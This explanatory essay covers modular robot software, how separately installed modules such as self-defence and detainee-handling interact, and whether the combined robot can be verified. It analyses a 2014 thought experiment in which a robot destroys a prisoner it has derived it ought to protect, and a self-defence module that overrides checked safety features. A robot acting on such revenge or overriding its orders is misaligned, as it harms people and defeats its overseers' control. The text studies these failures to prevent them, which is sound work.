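# Robots with separately installed ethics and self-defence modules, and how the combined robot can be verified

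## Robots with separately installed abilities

A robot's software usually comes in parts. One part reads the camera, another keeps the robot upright, and another plans a route. Owners of some recent robots can add more parts after delivery, like apps on a phone. A *module* is a piece of software that gives a robot one ability and that someone can install, replace or remove separately. Running several modules together as one system is called *composition*. Researchers have proposed modules for self-defence and for judging whether an action is permissible. For abilities like these, it matters a great deal whether modules that work correctly alone also work correctly together.

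On 30 November 2026, the Chinese robot maker LimX Dynamics installed a new skill on its full-size humanoid, Oli, in front of an audience in Shenzhen. Oli had no skill for fetching water before the one-click installation. Afterwards it picked up the water and handed it over without remote control, according to 快科技's *机器人也能像手机一样装技能！逐际动力人形机器人现场学会取水递水* (2026). The skill came from a store that LimX opened the same day. Developers can list a skill there once it has passed validation, and LimX can then send it to many robots.

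Suppose that the validation of the water skill was thorough, and that LimX tested Oli's walking software just as thoroughly before it shipped the robot. In general, checking every module is still not enough to check the whole robot. Engineers checked each module in the surroundings they had in mind for it, but its surroundings now include the other modules.

The stakes are still modest. At the same event, LimX's founder, Zhang Wei, said that no humanoid on view today will serve in future large-scale applications. Gasgoo's *LimX Dynamics' Zhang Wei* (2026) reports his complaint that the machines need one person with a remote control and two more to lift them off the rack, and that most of them give demonstrations, greet guests or carry simple loads. A minder nearby can catch a bad combination of skills. But LimX wants robots to work without minders, and its own measure of a robot's worth,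 as 快科技 explains it, subtracts the minders' cost.

### How modules are joined

The *robotic substrate* is the fixed base software, comparable to an operating system, on which people install the modules. A 2015 proposal would build an *ethical substrate* into it, which must approve every planned action and every change of modules. LimX calls its base software COSA. According to 智东西's *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026), COSA's top layer reasons with language and vision models and manages the robot's memory and skills, while the bottom layer controls balance.

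Much robotics research, and a fair part of the industry, uses the Robot Operating System (ROS). Despite its name, ROS is middleware, software that carries data between other programs. Each of those programs is a *node*, a single running process with one well-defined job. For example, a mobile robot may have separate nodes for processing camera images, estimating the robot's state, planning its motion and sending commands to the motors (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Nodes exchange *messages*, packets of data in an agreed format, over named channels called *topics*. Any number of nodes can publish (write) to a topic or subscribe to (read from) it (*dynamicalnodes*, 2026). A module installed on such a robot is one node or a package of several.

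The publisher has no information about which nodes subscribe to it. *Proposal of ROS-compliant FPGA Component for Low-Power Robotic Systems* (2015) treats this loose binding as the great advantage of the scheme, because a developer can add a node easily. A developer can also listen in on any topic without changing anything else, as *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) mentions for the current version of ROS. The disadvantage is that an old node's code and tests do not refer to the new node.

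Suppose a household robot has a walking module that slows down when a person is near. The module subscribes to a topic called "people", to which a detector node publishes the position of everyone it finds in the camera image. The owner then installs a fetching module. The robot has to look at a glass to grasp it, so on the way to the table the fetching module publishes a command to the topic "head", and the neck motor turns the head, where the camera is mounted. The camera now shows the table instead of the doorway, so the detector finds nobody and publishes an empty list. In response, the walking module goes up to full speed just as a child comes through the door.

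Neither the fetching module nor the walking module calls or mentions the other. Every node did exactly what its engineers had tested it to do. The failure came from assuming that an empty list means an empty path, which was reasonable as long as the head always faced the direction of travel.

ROS nodes can also affect each other through *parameters*, which are stored settings such as a top speed. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) describes how a user or another node can change them while the robot runs. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes them as a way for nodes to share data without direct messaging. A module for carrying full glasses might lower the top speed to avoid spills. A module for getting out of the way of a trolley would then be too slow, and an engineer who looked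 only for messages between the two modules would miss the interaction.

Two modules may send conflicting commands to the same legs. If both publish to the topic that the motor node reads, their commands arrive interleaved. Engineers therefore add an *arbiter*, a component that receives the competing commands and determines what reaches the motors. A simple arbiter ranks its sources. For example, the ROS package twist_mux, common on wheeled robots, gives each source of velocity commands a priority and a time limit. It passes on commands from the highest-priority source that has sent one within its time limit.

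Other arbiters blend the commands, which can cause collisions. If one module steers thirty degrees left around a post and another steers thirty degrees right, the average is straight ahead into the post, although either module alone would have missed it. Ranking the modules avoids this problem, but a ranking arbiter chooses commands by their source, without considering their effects, and a low-ranking module can be blocked indefinitely while a higher one keeps sending commands.

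These are constructed examples. The closest evidence to a field observation comes from software agents, programs such as Claude Code in which a language model chooses among installed skills to carry out a task. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports an audit of 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain any. The audit found a security hole that arose only when harmless skills by separate developers interacted, which the paper describes as the first such case reported outside a laboratory. Agents' skills pass data through files, environment variables and the text in the model's working context, which serve roughly the same purpose as topics and parameters in ROS. The finding shows that such holes occur in practice, but a single case is weak evidence of how often they occur in software agents, and weaker evidence of how often they would occur in robots.

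### What counts as a module today

The most familiar kind of module is code that an engineer wrote by hand. Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot maker, funds pledge at least 1b yuan* (2026) reports that Unitree, another Chinese manufacturer, provides an interface through which outside developers can run Python programs on its G1 and H1 humanoids. Some firms' whole business is adapting several manufacturers' robots to particular jobs. So the people who wrote a module may never have met the people who built the robot. Anyone who has the source code of a hand-written module can at least read it.

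Downloadable packages are newer. Unitree opened a public trial of its app store in December 2025, with three actions called Funny Actions, Twist Dance and Bruce Lee. Liao (2025), in *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing*, describes how a user connects the robot through a mobile app and sends it a motion program from the cloud with a single click. Users can also upload models they have trained and install other people's. Unitree's rival AgiBot had already released Link Craft, a free platform for creating robot movements without programming, in October 2025, according to EHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025).

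Unitree fully opened its store, under the name UniStore, on 7 May 2026. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026) names only the G1 as compatible and mentions dancing, boxing and striding, whereas Rambler's *Unitree открыла маркетплейс навыков для гуманоидов и робособак* counts 24 actions and adds the H1 and two four-legged models. Both describe what is mostly a catalogue of movements. The boxing and the Bruce Lee routine are choreography, and a self-defence module would also need a way to decide whether to strike at all.

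*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, finds the same limit from the technical side. Ideally, an owner who had downloaded "make coffee" and "clear the table" could combine them into a morning routine. The survey argues that today's motion packages cannot be combined this way because they are opaque and lack both shared interfaces and a way to reason about what must be true before each skill starts and what will be true after it ends. There is also no accepted standard for signing a robot skill or auditing where it came from. This may change, as AgiBot has announced plans for common interfaces and joint testing with the OpenAtom Foundation. The packages' failure to combine is not reassuring, because two skills that cannot be made into a third still use the same legs and camera.

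The third sort of module is a *learned policy*. A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does from what it senses. In a learned policy, no engineer writes the rule; training produces it by adjusting the parameters of a neural network. Examples include the trained models that users upload to Unitree's store and *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and output movements. In *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, Sridharan writes that these models are considered the state of the art for many problems in robotics, but calls them opaque and warns that they may make arbitrary decisions in unfamiliar situations. Sridharan is arguing for a rival design, so the criticism may be somewhat overstated, but few people who work with these networks would dispute that they are opaque.

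Vision-language-action models also don't fit neatly into the definition of a module. A network's parameters are easy to install as a file, but the same parameters may hold dozens of abilities, so an engineer can't remove one ability and keep the rest. Retraining the network to fold towels may also change how it pours water. It seems best to treat such a network as a single large module, and each retrained version as a replacement that needs checking again from the start.

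### The vocabulary of checking

An engineer can check a module by testing it or by proving something about it. An engineer who tests a hundred handovers of water learns only whether those hundred went well. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property, and the proof covers every case the model allows. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, point out that formal verification is usually feasible only on an abstraction of the robot, whereas engineers can test the code that will run. A proof about the household robot above might assume that the detector always reports everyone in the room. The proof would be correct, but the child would still be in danger if the real detector missed the child. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that confidence is highest where engineers have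 applied several methods to the same component.

*Model checking* is formal verification by exhaustive search. For example, an arbiter might receive requests to control a robot's legs from a stop button, a walking module and a fetching module. Each source is either requesting control or not, which gives eight combinations. Since one of the three sources or none of them controls the legs, there are 32 states in all. A model checker can examine every state and every possible next step to confirm that whenever the stop button requests control, it has control one step later. If the claim is false, the checker finds a sequence of steps that violates it. Each additional yes-or-no fact in the model doubles the number of combinations, so the time and memory needed grow quickly.

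*Theorem proving* proves the property mathematically, with software checking the steps. It suits claims that no finite search could cover, for instance that a route planner avoids every obstacle on a square map of any size. Cardoso and colleagues used a theorem prover on the planner of a simplified inspection rover. They recommended testing and simulation for obstacle detection, since that part may contain a learned component that formal methods cannot handle. They combined the results using *contracts*, which state what each module assumes and guarantees.

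That detector is close to being a *black-box module*, one whose code or learned parameters the verifier cannot inspect or interpret. The seller of a motion package may withhold its code. With a neural network, the verifier may have every parameter and still not understand it because, as Sridharan observes, even someone who traces a decision to particular parts of the network often cannot say what those parts mean. In both cases, the verifier can only give the module inputs and observe its outputs.

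The properties are of two main kinds. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as that the robot never walks faster than half a metre per second within a metre of a person. Any violation occurs within a finite stretch of behaviour, so a recording can show it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as that whoever asks for water gets it. A robot that never moves would meet the speed limit but would not bring anyone water. No finite recording can prove that a liveness property has been violated, because the robot might still bring the water later. The rover has a guarantee of this kind, that its decision-making component will eventually return the shortest path if the detector receives valid input. Adding a deadline, such as "within two minutes", turns the requirement into a safety property, because a recording can then show that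 the deadline was missed.

Safety and liveness concern what a robot does. Statements about what it ought to do can be written in *deontic logic*, which has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. For example, the water robot may be obliged to stop when someone says stop, permitted to cut through the kitchen, and forbidden to hand a child a scalding cup. Each operator can usually be defined from the others. An act is forbidden if omitting it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden.

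None of these operators controls the robot's motors. "It is obligatory that the robot stop" can be true while the robot keeps walking, and an ethics module may derive the right duties while something else controls the robot's legs. For example, in a 2014 thought experiment, a robot called Robert carries out an act that its own ethics module classes as forbidden.

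## Two modules that fail only together

Robert is a Nao, a small humanoid robot common in university laboratories. Its judgement that the act is forbidden comes from a module for handling prisoners. *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2014) uses Robert's story to explain how a robot could act against its own judgement of what it ought to do. The Greek word for this is *akrasia*, often translated as "weakness of will". The paper's human example is Jones, who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out and earnestly wants not to, but gives in when the company is good.

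The researchers think bad engineering could produce a purely "intellectual" akrasia in a robot, though they do not think a robot can be a person or suffer from greed or sloth as people do. They worry most about military robots, where a single instance might be disastrous. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work. According to a news item from their university, RPI (*Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong*, 2014), the aim is to capture emotions such as vengefulness in "Vulcan" logic.

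### Robert and the sparkbot

Robert starts out as a rescue robot. Its makers install a self-defence module, *selfd*, so that it can protect itself in the field. Later its handlers give it a second job, taking and managing detainees, and install a module called *deta* for the purpose. They do so cheerfully, because someone has "shown" that deta is free of problems too. (The quotation marks are the authors'.)

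Enemy robots called sparkbots have driven into Robert, toppled it and damaged it badly. This is assumed to have left Robert with a lasting desire to destroy any sparkbot it can, whose strength is rated from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible).

In the first of two sequences, Robert is under orders to detain any sparkbot it meets. It immobilises one and holds it, but then its desire for revenge grows. Robert proves that it ought not to destroy the prisoner, and destroys it anyway. In the second sequence, Robert resists the desire because a hierarchy of ethical reasoning programs, connected at the operating-system level, controls its actions.

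The group acted this out with real robots. Their laboratory, the RAIR Lab, lists a program called ShadowProver as the theorem prover behind the akrasia demonstration. The demonstration is evidence that software can derive a duty and that a robot can then violate it, but not that such a desire would arise in a working robot, since the collision, the desire and its strength are all premises of the story. There could still be two modules, each acceptable alone, that behave this way when combined. That claim depends on the formal model, and the robots add little support for it.

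### One stock of statements for the whole robot

In the model, a robot consists of a robotic substrate, *rs*, and modules *m1* to *mn*. The substrate and each module have a *knowledge base*, a set of logical statements that describes what the module knows, can do, wants or treats as obligatory. To find out what the robot will do, one pools all the statements and derives conclusions from the pool:

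KB(rs) ∪ KB(m1) ∪ … ∪ KB(mn) ⊢ φ

The symbol ∪ means union, and ⊢ means that φ follows from the statements on its left. Pooling matters because two sets of statements can together imply a conclusion that neither implies alone. If one module contains "any machine that has toppled me is a target" and another contains "machine 7 toppled me", then "machine 7 is a target" follows only from the two combined. An inspector who lists every consequence of each knowledge base separately will miss it.

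The paper presents it as an advantage that one can reason about a module in this way without knowing what it is made of, so the module might be a neural network. It bases this on the fact that theorem proving in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", can simulate any computation. For example, two statements can describe a counting program: the counter reads 0 at step 0, and whenever it reads *n* at step *t*, it reads *n* + 1 at step *t* + 1. From these, a prover can derive that the counter reads 3 at step 3, and its derivation follows the program's run step by step. Any other program can be simulated in the same way, with more statements.

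This is correct, but it guarantees only that a description of every module exists. Writing that description down requires the module's code. For a neural network, the description consists of statements about millions of numbers and how to multiply them, with no mention of prisoners or duties. A knowledge base that includes "the robot desires to destroy machine 7" is someone's interpretation of the network, and it may be wrong.

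Pooling also requires a shared vocabulary. Suppose selfd stores the sparkbot as "machine 7" and deta stores it as "detainee 3". Robert is about to destroy its own detainee, but nobody can derive this without a statement that the two names refer to the same thing. Modules from separate developers would often have this problem.

The pool contains nothing about how the modules are connected unless someone writes it down. The paper mentions this as a convenience, since a robot can change over its lifetime without anyone having to worry about the connections. But if an arbiter decides which module controls the arms, its rule has to appear in the substrate's knowledge base. Otherwise, the derived conclusions will describe a robot without that rule.

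### The eight conditions

The statements are in the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, or DCEC\*. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) explains that the core of this logic is the event calculus, a way of describing events and their effects. For example, closing a gripper starts the condition "the prisoner is held", and opening the gripper ends it. Every variable has a type, such as agent, action or moment.

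Operators for states of mind extend this core. In *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), for example, K(*a*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* knows at time *t* that φ. B, D and I similarly stand for belief, desire and intention. When applied to a robot, these words label statements in its knowledge base and don't imply that Robert feels anything.

The operator O expresses a conditional obligation, that *a* ought to do something given Φ. *Learning Ex Nihilo* includes the condition because a plain "ought" leads to contradictions. Suppose that Robert ought not to dent its prisoner, and that it ought to be the case that if there is no dent, Robert does not call a mechanic. If Robert does dent the prisoner, it ought to call one. Robert dents the prisoner. In the standard logic of a plain "ought", the first two statements imply a duty not to call a mechanic, and the last two imply a duty to call one. Attaching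 a condition to each duty can avoid this contradiction.

The definition of akrasia has eight conditions, stated first in words and then as the formulas D1 to D8. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019), a set of lecture slides, reproduces both versions. Here are the conditions applied to Robert (*r*), in shortened notation. *h* stands for "Robert holds the prisoner unharmed", *d* for "Robert destroys the prisoner", t(h) and t(d) for the times of these acts, and Γ for the pooled statements.

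| | In words | Formal version, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robert believes that it ought to hold the prisoner | B(r, now, O(r, t(h), Φ, h)) |
| 2 | Robert desires to destroy the prisoner | D(r, now, d) |
| 3 | Destroying the prisoner rules out holding it | d ⇒ ¬h |
| 4 | Robert knows this | K(r, now, d ⇒ ¬h) |
| 5 | At the time of the act, the desire overrides the belief | I(r, t(d), d) ∧ ¬I(r, t(d), h) |
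| 6 | Robert destroys the prisoner | d |
| 7 | The act results from the desire | 7a: Γ ∪ {D(r, now, d)} ⊢ d; 7b: Γ − {D(r, now, d)} ⊬ d |
| 8 | Afterwards, Robert believes that it ought to have held the prisoner | B(r, later, O(r, t(h), Φ, h)) |

The paper calls condition 5 humbling. A person who gives in to temptation usually feels a surge of emotion, which the paper holds out no hope of capturing in mathematics. The condition instead requires only that Robert intends the forbidden act and does not intend the obligatory one. Condition 8, which the slides label "Regret", also requires little, since Robert meets it if nothing deletes the belief in condition 1.

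Condition 7 is about derivability itself, whereas the other conditions are formulas derived from the pool. It requires that the act follow when the desire is among the premises (7a) and not follow when the desire is removed (7b). Together, 7a and 7b express "because of the desire" in a logic that has no operator for "because".

### A small reconstruction

The five statements below show how two harmless modules can meet all eight conditions together. They are a simplified reconstruction, not the original axioms.

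The substrate contains one statement:

1. If the robot desires an act at strength 4 or 5, it intends that act and performs it, and it does not intend any act that it knows to be incompatible with it.

The self-defence module contains one statement, which it stored after machine 7 toppled Robert:

2. The robot desires, at strength 4, to destroy machine 7.

The detainee module contains three:

3. Machine 7 is the robot's prisoner.
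4. The robot believes, now and later, that it ought to hold its prisoners unharmed.
5. Destroying a machine is incompatible with holding it unharmed, and the robot knows this.

With only selfd installed on the substrate, statements 1 and 2 imply that Robert destroys machine 7. But Robert has no belief about what it ought to do with machine 7, so condition 1 fails and Robert is not akratic. Its makers may also see nothing wrong with its behaviour, since the only sparkbots it meets are loose in the field and trying to run it over. With only deta installed, Robert has the duty and knows what would violate it, but no statement gives it a desire to destroy anything, so conditions 2, 5 and 6 fail.

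Taken together, the five statements make Robert akratic. Statement 2 gives condition 2, and statements 1 and 2 together give the act itself (condition 6). Statements 3 and 4 give the belief in the duty, now and later (conditions 1 and 8). Statement 5 gives conditions 3 and 4, and together with statements 1 and 2 it gives condition 5. Without statement 2, the act no longer follows, so condition 7 also holds.

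The installed modules and the substrate have this property together, though neither selfd nor deta has it alone. If the substrate's threshold were 5 instead of 4, the same two modules would not make Robert akratic. Even a pair of modules tested together on one robot therefore needs another check on a robot with a different substrate.

### Harm that the definition misses

Because of condition 7b, adding a module can change whether Robert counts as akratic. Suppose the handlers install a third module, which keeps exits clear by making the robot crush any disabled machine that blocks a doorway. Robert has immobilised its prisoner, machine 7, in a doorway. The prisoner's destruction now follows from the new rule as well as from the desire, so it still follows if we delete the desire. Condition 7b fails, and by the definition Robert is not akratic, even though it still destroys the prisoner while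 believing that it ought not to, and has the same "regret" afterwards.

In a classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion, so adding the third module can make only condition 7b fail. Installing more software can therefore turn an akratic robot into a non-akratic one without changing its movements. The second source could also be another desire. A robot with two independent desires for revenge, each strong enough on its own to make it act, would not be akratic with respect to either.

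The paper's own example avoids this problem. The paper mentions a soldier who has full clearance to kill an enemy and happens to get his revenge by doing so, but it deliberately uses a case in which Robert can get revenge only by overriding an order. That makes the demonstration clean, though installed modules will not always conflict in this way. Replacing 7b with a counterfactual, "if Robert had not had the desire, it would not have destroyed the prisoner", would not help much, because with the third module installed that is false too. Philosophers know this difficulty from cases in which two assassins fire at once and either bullet would have killed the victim. A later paper, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017), models such counterfactuals in the same family of logics.

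The minus sign in 7b also has a more technical problem. In the reconstruction, selfd stored the desire as a statement, so one could delete it. A programmer would more likely write a general rule, "the robot desires, at strength 4, to destroy any machine that has toppled it", plus a record that machine 7 did so. The desire then follows from statements in the pool without being in the pool itself. Subtracting it changes nothing, so the act still follows and the verdict is again "not akratic". The remedy is to remove enough premises that the desire no longer follows, which logicians call contraction. But there are several ways to do that, such as dropping the rule or dropping the record, and the definition would have to specify one.

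The modules might contradict each other. For example, selfd might contain "machine 7 is hostile" and deta "no prisoner is hostile", each of which is sensible in its own module. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including "Robert destroys the prisoner", with or without the desire. So 7b fails, whatever the robot does. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) call inconsistency "a virtual guarantee" when one agent has to combine reports from many others. They are writing about separate agents, but modules from several developers are in much the same position.

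DCEC\* also has a way of producing contradictions that bears directly on akrasia. In the reconstruction, deta states only that Robert *believes* it has a duty. Suppose a programmer adds that Robert really has the duty, and that Robert believes the duty's condition Φ to hold at the moment of acting. One of the logic's rules of inference allows the following step:

- The agent believes Φ.
- The agent believes that, given Φ, it ought to do the act.
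- The agent ought, given Φ, to do the act.
- Therefore the agent knows that it intends to do the act.

Whatever an agent knows is true, so Robert intends to hold the prisoner, but condition 5 requires that Robert not intend this. Under another rule, an agent that intends an act also perceives that the act happens, and perception counts as knowledge. Robert therefore holds the prisoner unharmed at the same moment as it destroys the prisoner.

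An agent in this logic that has a duty and recognises it at the moment of acting will do its duty. That is close to the view of Plato's Socrates that nobody knowingly does wrong, which is odd because the logic is meant to model people and robots that knowingly do wrong. The definition avoids the contradiction if Robert is wrong about its duty, or if it recognises the duty before it acts but not while it acts. The formal version does keep the times of recognition and action separate. But the pool can still become inconsistent when a robot has a real duty and recognises it throughout, which is the case that matters most for safety.

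In this last case, deleting the desire may remove the contradiction. If it does, 7b holds and the verdict is "akratic". That verdict is correct but of little value, because the same pool can also be used to prove that Robert never touched the prisoner.

A cruder test seems better for someone who wants to know whether the robot will do harm. It checks first that the pool is consistent, and then whether Robert does something that rules out what it believes it ought to do (conditions 1, 3 and 6). This catches the doorway module, the double desire and the desire that follows from a rule. Condition 7 is still useful afterwards for diagnosis, because if the act no longer follows once the desire is removed, the engineers know which statement to change.

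A computer cannot always complete either test. A prover that looks for a derivation stops when it finds one, but it may search forever when there is none. Condition 7b, the claim that selfd is harmless alone, and the claim of consistency all say that no derivation exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it follows from given premises. First-order logic can simulate any program, a fact the paper also uses to describe black-box modules. A prover that always gave an answer could therefore determine whether any given program will ever stop, which Turing showed to be impossible.

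A finite search settles five statements about one sparkbot, so they don't pose this problem. But automation of the full DCEC\* was still at an early stage five years after the demonstration. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) offers what it describes as sketches of an algorithm that helps with some aspects of that automation.

### Weakness of will or a missing priority

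Freedman (2017) describes akrasia in people as a failure of control rather than an absence of it. The person who eats the cheesecake acts intentionally and voluntarily, against what she judges she ought to do. It is hard to find anything in Robert that corresponds to control in this sense. Under statement 1 of the reconstruction, any desire of strength 4 or more drives the motors, and the belief about the duty has no influence on them. Anyone who reads statement 1 can predict what will happen. An engineer would say that two modules issued incompatible commands and that nobody had decided which should take priority.

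The repair also looks like engineering. Adding the words "unless the robot believes that it ought to do something incompatible with the act" to statement 1 removes the akrasia without strengthening a will. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) had already proposed a stricter priority, under which a robot performs only actions that it can prove to be permissible. A robot that really worked this way would not perform an action it couldn't prove permissible, however strongly it desired to.

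This may be consistent with the 2014 paper, which attributes Robert's behaviour to "unintended consequences of improper engineering" and describes it as seeming akratic from the outside. But Condition 7 suggests that Robert also acts *for* a reason, revenge. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis 2021) separates the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which an agent acts. A robot's programming and surroundings give reasons of the first kind. So does a derivation that needs the desire as a premise, but by itself it doesn't establish that the robot acts for a reason.

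Still, "akrasia" conveys that the robot acts against its own judgment, which "conflicting commands" leaves out. Robert's knowledge base already implies that it ought not to destroy the prisoner. The household robot that sped up as a child came through the door had no information that a child was there, so no ranking of its modules would have helped. Better use of existing knowledge could prevent failures like Robert's, which makes them a good target for a check inside the robot. The RAIR Lab describes such a check as counterfactual reasoning, in which the robot concludes that if it had hurt the prisoner, it would have committed an akratic act.

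### Whether selfd was sound

The story depends on selfd having no problems by itself, and a careful reviewer might dispute that. Robert has already immobilised the sparkbot when he destroys it. A module that still aims to destroy a machine after the danger has passed is hardly a self-defence module, so statement 2 should fail inspection before anyone considers installing deta. On this view, selfd was faulty from the start, and installing deta only created the conditions for the fault to appear.

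The objection is valid for the example, but a better selfd would not remove the general problem. Suppose selfd contains no lasting desires. It strikes a machine only while that machine is pushing Robert hard enough to topple him. Reviewers test it against charging sparkbots, parked sparkbots and clumsy bystanders, and it passes. Then the handlers install deta, which holds a prisoner by clamping it against Robert's chest. The prisoner's wheels are still turning, so the pressure sensors register a hard push and selfd strikes. Robert wants no revenge in this version, and each module does what its specification requires. The reviewers had checked selfd's criterion for an attack only on machines that Robert was not holding.

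## What a self-defence module decides

A self-defence module has to decide whether an attack is happening, attribute the threat to someone, judge whether force is necessary and proportionate, choose a response, and stop when the threat ends. Robert's module made the first of these decisions when it treated the push of a prisoner's wheels as an attack.

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry linen at night and has installed a module that lets the robot protect people. A visitor is holding a nurse against a corridor wall and hitting her. The robot could push him away, but only if the module gets the right input at every step.

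### From detection to stopping

To detect the attack, the module needs camera images, sound, contact forces and some model of how people normally behave. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a robot would have to distinguish real attacks from jokes, skits and play-fighting. Some attacks, such as poisoning or long-term abuse by a carer, may never look like attacks. If the module raises a false alarm, the robot pushes someone who was only playing, and if it misses an attack, the robot keeps working on the linen and doesn't respond. A criminal might cause either error by feeding the sensors false signals.

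Attribution requires more than locating the person throwing punches. If the robot comes round the corner just as the nurse shoves the visitor off, it may take her for the attacker. Once it has identified the right person, the module must still determine whether he is *liable* to defensive force, meaning that using force on him would not violate his rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes several rival accounts of liability. On the culpability account, people are liable only if they are to blame for the threat. The responsibility account also counts blameless people as liable, provided they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware of the danger. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account, even someone blown down a well by the wind is liable if she will otherwise kill the person she lands on, because she has no right to kill that person.

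These accounts disagree if the man hitting the nurse is a delirious patient. The causal account permits force against him, but under the other two he keeps his usual rights. Some cases are less clear-cut, such as those Bazargan (2016) discusses in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, where cognitively impaired people are partly responsible for a threat but not culpable. The camera may record the same movements in all of these cases.

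Force is *necessary* if no less harmful option would avert the threat. It is *proportionate* if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. To judge both, the module must forecast what the visitor will do next, what a push will do to him, and whether a gentler option would work. If it underestimates the robot's strength, the robot may break a man's ribs in response to a slap.

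Necessity depends on who is responsible for the attack as well as on how much injury each option would cause. The philosopher McMahan describes a victim who can stop an attack either by breaking the attacker's arm or by doing a smaller harm to an innocent bystander. He argues that the victim ought to break the arm, since only the attacker has made himself liable to harm. A module that only minimised total harm would hurt the bystander.

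The module doesn't have to work out what the visitor deserves. Quong separates defence from punishment and gives desert no role in defensive harm. But blame may still affect how much force is permissible. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that innocent aggressors lose only their right against necessary force, while culpable ones also lose certain rights against unnecessary force. A robot is unlikely to establish culpability in a few seconds, so it seems safer to limit it to necessary force against everyone.

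A self-defence module decides whether to retreat, warn, block or use force. To choose, it needs a map of the exits, a working alarm and knowledge of the local law. Cooney and colleagues report that 28 US states impose no duty to retreat on people who are where they may lawfully be, whereas Japanese law allows defence only when the aggression is otherwise unavoidable. These rules are for people, and it is unclear how courts would apply them to robots. Wrong input can make even a mild response useless. In 2019 a woman pressed the emergency button on a security robot to report a fight, but the button was not connected to the police.

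Using force may also require the robot to switch off another safety feature. A driverless car escaping a violent carjacker, for example, might have to override the feature that stops it from running people over. Installing a self-defence module can therefore undo a safety measure that engineers had already checked.

To stop at the right time, the module needs fresh evidence that the threat continues. Frowe describes an account on which force counts as defensive only if it is a means of averting a threat, though it need not be the least harmful means. On that account, a second push after the visitor has let go isn't defence. If the robot pins him to the floor, his struggling may register as a continued attack, so the robot holds him harder and he struggles more. But if the module releases him as soon as he goes limp, he can easily get free by pretending to give up.

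### Itself, property or another person

Cooney and colleagues define robot self-defence as the use of force to protect a person in the robot's care from immediate physical danger when safe retreat is impossible. They exclude cases where a robot defends only itself, because its owner can repair or replace it.

Vandals destroyed HitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, on its way across the United States, and children have kicked a robot called Robovie. Such attacks are a reason to protect robots, but hardly a reason to let them hit children. On most accounts of liability, an attacker becomes liable by threatening someone's rights, and it is doubtful that a robot has any. Any justification for force would therefore have to come from the rights of other people, such as the robot's owner or a patient who may depend on the equipment it carries. One group of researchers reduced the risk of attacks by children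 by planning the robot's path differently. When only the robot is at stake, retreat and warning seem enough.

The basic case for defending property is that theft and vandalism wrong its owner. The case is stronger for a firearm or a medical device, whose theft could endanger someone. But using force to protect a television, which the owner can usually replace, may cause a permanent injury such as a broken neck. A robot guarding property also resembles a spring gun, which fires at whoever trips a wire. Cooney and colleagues report that the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh rejects this comparison because robots will have some ability to distinguish deadly threats from innocent mistakes and petty crime. Her argument depends on the robot's detection and attribution, which nobody has yet shown to be reliable enough.

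The case for letting a robot use force is strongest when it defends a third person. The victim is often weaker than the attacker, who chooses the time and place, and a human who steps in may get hurt. A robot can take blows that would justify a person in striking back, so it could use less force than a human defender.

The opposing view is that a robot should not injure anyone, even to help someone else. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, argue that healthcare robots must follow the principle of nonmaleficence, which treats causing harm as worse than allowing it and, in their version, forbids harming one person even to protect many others. Taken strictly, this rules out the push in the corridor if it is likely to injure the visitor. They also argue that people should work with a robot only if they reasonably believe it will respect their own moral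 obligations. But a human colleague would be morally permitted to pull the visitor off the nurse, so it is not obvious that a robot held to the same obligations must stand by.

### What people said they would accept

Cooney and colleagues combined a literature review with a survey. For the review, they took the first 50 results from each of ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar, and added 60 papers by hand. After removing 12 duplicates and excluding 91 others, they had 107 papers. None dealt directly with self-defence as a secondary function of a social robot, so the review draws mainly on related subjects, such as police robots, military robots and people's violence towards robots.

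For the survey, the researchers recruited 304 people in Japan through an agency and 307 in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After discarding invalid answers, they had 299 participants in Japan and 249 in the United States. Participants watched eight animated clips, each eight seconds long, in which a defender stopped an attacker. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they could accept the defender's actions.

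Average acceptance fell below neutral only when Japanese participants rated a driverless car that pushed an attacker away. The car and a humanoid robot using lethal force were the least accepted defenders overall. Acceptance was highest when a humanoid robot pushed or disarmed an attacker who was using lethal force, although Americans rated these clips significantly higher only than the clips of the car and the lethal robot. Americans accepted the lethal robot more than the Japanese did. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot, and Americans showed no significant preference.

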